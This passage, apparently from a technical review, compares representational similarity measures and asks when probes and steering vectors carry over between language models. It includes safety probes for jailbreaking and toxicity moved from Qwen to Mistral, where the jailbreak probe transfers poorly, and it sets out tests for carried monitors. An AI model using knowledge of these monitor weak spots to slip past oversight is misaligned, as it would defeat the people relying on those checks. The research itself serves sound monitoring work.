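On the rings, the x and y coordinates each have a variance of 1.25, and the height has a variance of 2.25c². The score works out as

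CKA = √(3.125 / (3.125 + (2.25c²)²))

where 3.125 is 2 × 1.25².

| Lift c | CKA | Agreement on "outer ring" | Displacement after the best fit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agreement on "outer ring" is exactly 0 because the two class means coincide in the flat network. Its readout therefore has zero weights and gives every input a score of 0, regardless of the lifted network's readout. CKA barely changes at c = 0.1 because it weights each direction by the square of its variance, and the height has very little variance. Average agreement can therefore be high even when agreement on one concept stored in a low-variance direction is zero.

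Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets. If K_A and K_B are the matrices that turn a target into each network's scores, the best and worst agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_A K_B + K_B K_A). On the rings, the best target is horizontal position and the worst agreement is 0. The worst agreement is uninformative when there are more inputs than coordinates in the two networks together, because some labellings are then unreadable in both networks and the smallest eigenvalue is never above 0. It is more useful to check the agreement on a specific concept, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons driven by a hypothesis.

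Changing the penalty changes what the average can detect. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) penalises the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, so a direction with little variance counts as much as any other. On the rings, the corresponding score is 2/√6, or about 0.82, for every lift above 0. But CCA gives a perfect score to almost any two networks that have more coordinates than there are inputs, because a readout can then fit any target.

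Procrustes distance is closer to the margin guarantee because it adds up the squared displacements after the best rotation. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, guarantees a small average difference between the two networks' readouts. The converse can fail when the networks differ in many directions at once. On raw activations, a Procrustes distance below the margin is enough to preserve a cut, because no single displacement can exceed the total. This condition is very strict with thousands of inputs, since all their displacements count towards the total.

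### Information that a linear probe can use

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the type of probe part of the definition of similarity. The usable information about a concept is how much the best probe of a chosen type reduces prediction loss compared with ignoring the activation. For "outer ring", linear probes get 0 bits of usable information from the flat rings and 1 bit from the lifted ones, while quadratic probes get 1 bit from both. Whether the two networks hold the same usable information about the concept therefore depends on the type of probe.

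Two networks are provably equally useful for every task that depends on the input if maps of the chosen type can translate each network's activations into the other's without loss. Both directions matter, as the linear maps between the flat and lifted rings showed.

The experiments covered 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. When each layer's activations almost perfectly predicted the other's, the rest of the second network nearly always worked about as well on activations translated from the first layer as on its own. Many pairs also worked well together without such a match, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The tasks were the ones the models had been trained to perform, which probably depend on strong directions, so the results are weaker evidence about a rare concept that the training task hardly uses.

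### Equal outputs and the last layer

There is one place in a network where theory does predict an affine match. A language model's last layer multiplies the activation by a matrix U to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose two models give identical logits for every input:

U_B h_B = U_A h_A

If U_B ignores no direction in activation space, some matrix U_B⁺ undoes it, and

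h_B = (U_B⁺ U_A) h_A

so network B's activations are a linear function of network A's. Lee and Kondor prove that this function is unique and reversible under four assumptions. The logits must be equal, the two layers must have the same width, the activations must not all lie in a smaller subspace, and neither matrix may ignore a direction. If the last layer also adds a constant to each logit, the match can include a shift, which makes it affine. A similar result holds when only the output probabilities are equal.

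The rings cannot satisfy these assumptions. If the lifted network's logits depend on the height, the flat network cannot reproduce them, because its logits are weighted sums of x and y. If the logits do not depend on the height, the lifted network's matrix ignores that direction. Language models may meet the assumption about directions fairly easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates.

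Real models never produce identical logits, so Lee and Kondor add an approximate version. If the root-mean-square difference between the logits is at most ε, a linear map predicts h_B with a root-mean-square error of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which U_B stretches any direction. The bound is loose if U_B barely stretches some direction, because σ is then small. With σ = 0.01, a logit difference of 0.0015 allows an error of up to 0.15, which is as large as the height difference between the rings and the cut at c = 0.1.

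### Similar probabilities can hide different activations

Training and evaluation usually compare output probabilities instead of logits. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives little weight to outcomes to which both models assign low probability. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their activations close together.

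One construction starts with a model whose activations form one cluster per label. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, and each label's vector in the last layer moves with its cluster. As these vectors grow longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label for every input. The KL divergence between them approaches 0, but the clusters stay where they are. The models still rank the wrong labels differently, which hardly affects the KL divergence. For example, if one model gives a wrong label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the KL divergence is below 0.000004 in either direction, yet the gap between the right and wrong logits differs by 4.6.

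The same paper reports that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, performed similarly but had clearly dissimilar activations. In synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar activations.

The follow-up paper *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between two models' logits directly. It proves that a small root-mean-square difference in logits does force the activations towards a linear match. A small difference also limits how much worse a linear probe for any given concept can be in the second model than in the first. This limit is loose for concepts in directions that barely affect the logits.

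KL divergence gives a bound too, if no probability falls below some floor τ, but the bound is too weak to be useful. With τ = 0.00001, the squared logit distance can be up to 53 million times the KL divergence.

They tested the difference by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified bird images, and its training also made an attribute of each bird, such as crest colour, linearly decodable from its last layer. With 33 attributes, guessing would be right 3% of the time.

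| Model | Accuracy, type of bird | Accuracy, linear probe for attribute | Linear similarity to teacher (mean CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but the accuracy of its linear probes for attributes fell almost to chance. This is the clearest trained example of two networks that behave alike on their task but differ in what a linear probe can decode. It is not an example of preserved neighbours, however. On a separate synthetic dataset, where the paper shows the activations, the KL student also changed which classes lay next to each other.

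The other two students' average linear similarity to the teacher was 0.99, yet probe accuracy still dropped by 17 to 20 percentage points. As with CKA on the rings, the concepts of interest became less linearly decodable despite a nearly perfect average. The networks had only ten coordinates in the last layer, and nobody has yet run the same comparison on large language models.

### Earlier layers and different behaviour

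Researchers usually apply probes and steering vectors at middle layers, where the argument from equal outputs is much weaker. The last layer is a single matrix, but the layers after a middle layer are nonlinear and can undo a warp. Suppose two networks both output x² + y² for every input. The first holds the flat rings at its tenth layer and computes the squares afterwards. The second computes the squares earlier, so it holds the lifted rings at its tenth layer. At that layer, a plane can separate the outer ring from the inner one only in the second network.

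*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds a related limit for an attacker who tries to reconstruct a network from its outputs. In a toy model, the outputs determine how the block below the last layer behaves on the inputs that reach it, but not its width or its response to unused directions.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a positive result for middle layers. They assume that the later layers change short distances by at most a factor of 1 + L in either direction, and that training fully determines the final outputs. Two trained copies of the network then agree at the middle layer, up to rotation, reflection and shift, with a worst-case error of

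ε = C √(2L + L²)

where C does not depend on the model. Because this is a worst-case error, it fits the margin guarantee directly: if ε is below the margin, the cut survives. But the error shrinks slowly. A distortion of 1% still allows an error of 0.14C, and reducing that to a tenth requires about a hundredth of the distortion. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. It fails completely in the ring example, where the later layers send all 100 points on a ring to the same output.

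The architecture of transformers, which most language models use, also gives a reason to expect many concepts to be linearly decodable before the last layer. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that transformers pass information between components through linear maps. They argue that any feature a component reads through such a map must occupy a linear subspace. This makes linear probes a sensible default, but it does not establish at which layer a particular concept becomes linearly decodable. For example, a component could read x and y linearly and compute x² + y² itself, so no flat cut would separate "outer ring" until the next layer.

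Every result here assumes that the two models have equal or nearly equal outputs, but a team usually wants to carry a probe to a newer model because it is more capable, and so behaves differently. The models may also have different vocabularies and widths. Nelson and colleagues cite an extension to last layers of different widths, but it guarantees a match only on a shared subspace, and the concept may lie outside that subspace.

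### Carrying monitors without new labels

Affine maps often work better in practice than these theorems guarantee. Lee and Kondor trained probes for safety-related concepts on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and transferred them to other models, including Mistral 7B from a different developer. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and the receiving model, then fitted a linear map between their activations, restricted to the 11 directions read by a set of 11 probes. They used labels in the receiving model only to measure the result.

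| Concept | AUC in Qwen 7B | AUC in Mistral 7B | AUC in an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Sentiment transferred almost perfectly, while jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) kept only about a third of its above-chance AUC. The two probes were equally good in the original model, so their AUC there did not predict this difference. The untrained network is a useful control because a map can pick up crude features of the text, such as particular words, from any network. This may explain part of the apparent success for harmful content.

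Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to choose the best of eight replies. This cut the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with from 73.8% to 58.4%.

Lee and Kondor propose a check that needs no labels, the in-span fraction, which is the share of a new probe's direction that lies within the directions the bank covers. The fraction was only 0.014 for a probe for privacy violations. This probe reached an AUC of 0.68 in Mistral with the restricted map and 0.93 with an ordinary map between full activations. Lee and Kondor count the second result as a risk, because nothing in the full map indicates in advance whether the transfer will work. The warning is fair, but the full map still produced a far better monitor. A low in-span fraction is therefore a reason to add the probe to the bank or test it, since the probe may still transfer well.

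### Agreement up to a rotation

Requiring two models to match up to a rotation is much more restrictive than allowing any affine map. Recent evidence suggests that language models come fairly close to meeting this requirement when we compare how their activations affect outputs, rather than the activations themselves. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) makes this comparison using the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix that gives the change in the final activation for a small change at an earlier layer. Averaged over many texts, the Jacobian yields one vector per word, which is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

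Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the CKA between these sets of word vectors rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. With shuffled words, it was 0.002. Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map 300 other words' vectors from one model to another. They measured how each vector changed the probabilities of about 2,500 further words. In late layers, the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those from the receiving model's own vectors, which is 92% of the 0.78 achieved by the best unrestricted linear map.

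The theory doesn't guarantee this, because models with equal outputs can have representations that differ by any reversible linear map, including one that stretches some directions far more than others. Murphy and Brostow suggest that models trained on the same world may learn the same relations among concepts, but they don't test this explanation.

The agreement is limited. Vectors carried between language models and image classifiers trained without text had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Vision models trained without labels or captions showed no such agreement, although their activations did align with those of language models. Similar activations therefore do not ensure that the same push has the same effect. The vectors also represent single common words, and the comparison averages over them, so it provides little evidence about a concept such as deception,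 which no single word captures.

### Tests before relying on a carried tool

No general agreement score guarantees that a particular concept is preserved, so a team that moves a probe or steering vector from one model to another has to test it in the second model.

The most direct way to test a probe is to run it on a small set of labelled examples. Lee and Kondor found that 25 labels from the receiving model rarely improved a carried probe, so a few labels may be more useful for testing than for retraining. With 25 positive and 25 negative examples, a useless probe's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.08. A test of that size is enough to identify a probe as good as the sentiment probe, but the jailbreaking probe's score of 0.67 would be only about two standard deviations above chance. AUC does not depend on the probe's threshold, so the test can miss a badly placed one. It can also miss forms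 of the concept that the examples do not include.

If the carried probe fails, comparing a new linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier in the receiving model helps to locate the problem. If both work, the problem is probably in the map. If only the nearest-neighbour classifier works, the receiving model probably has no good linear boundary for the concept, as with the flat rings.

The information may be present even if both the nearest-neighbour classifier and the linear probe fail. The classifier can miss a concept in a weak direction, and the probe may need more labels to find it. Suppose 200 inputs are scattered over a square with sides of 10, and the concept raises an input 0.02 above the square wherever it lies. Nearest neighbours are typically about 0.35 apart, so the classifier performs close to chance, although height alone separates the classes perfectly.

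The team should check the fitted map separately, along the probe's direction rather than over all coordinates. To do this, they run held-out texts through both models and compare the original probe's scores with the scores that the map predicts. In the rings example, this check would have shown that the map explained none of the variance in height, even though it explained 99.1% of the total variance. The check needs no labels, but it needs texts that contain the concept. Suppose a probe's score has a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the concept raises the score by 3. If 1% of the texts contain the concept, a map that loses it completely can still explain 92% of the variance in the score. If half of the texts contain it, the same map can explain only 31%.

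A poor result on this check is not conclusive either, because an error unrelated to the concept adds noise but may leave most pairs in the right order. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained less than half of the overall variance on concept texts, but the carried probes kept most of their above-chance AUC.

For a steering vector, only a behavioural test is convincing, since adding the vector can raise a probe's score without changing what the model does. A good test compares the carried vector with a random vector, and with the receiving model's own difference of means if labels allow, at strengths that cause equal side effects. It also includes inputs on which the vector should do nothing. Murphy and Brostow carried word vectors from four language models, three of them text-only, into a model that describes images, and made it report, for example, an elephant in a photo of a dog. The carried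 vectors succeeded in 87% of such tests, but they also made the model name the new object in 26% of plain grey images. Without the grey images, the vectors would have seemed more precise than they were. Even a careful test covers only the prompts and behaviours in it, so a vector that reliably changes one-word answers may still fail in a long conversation.
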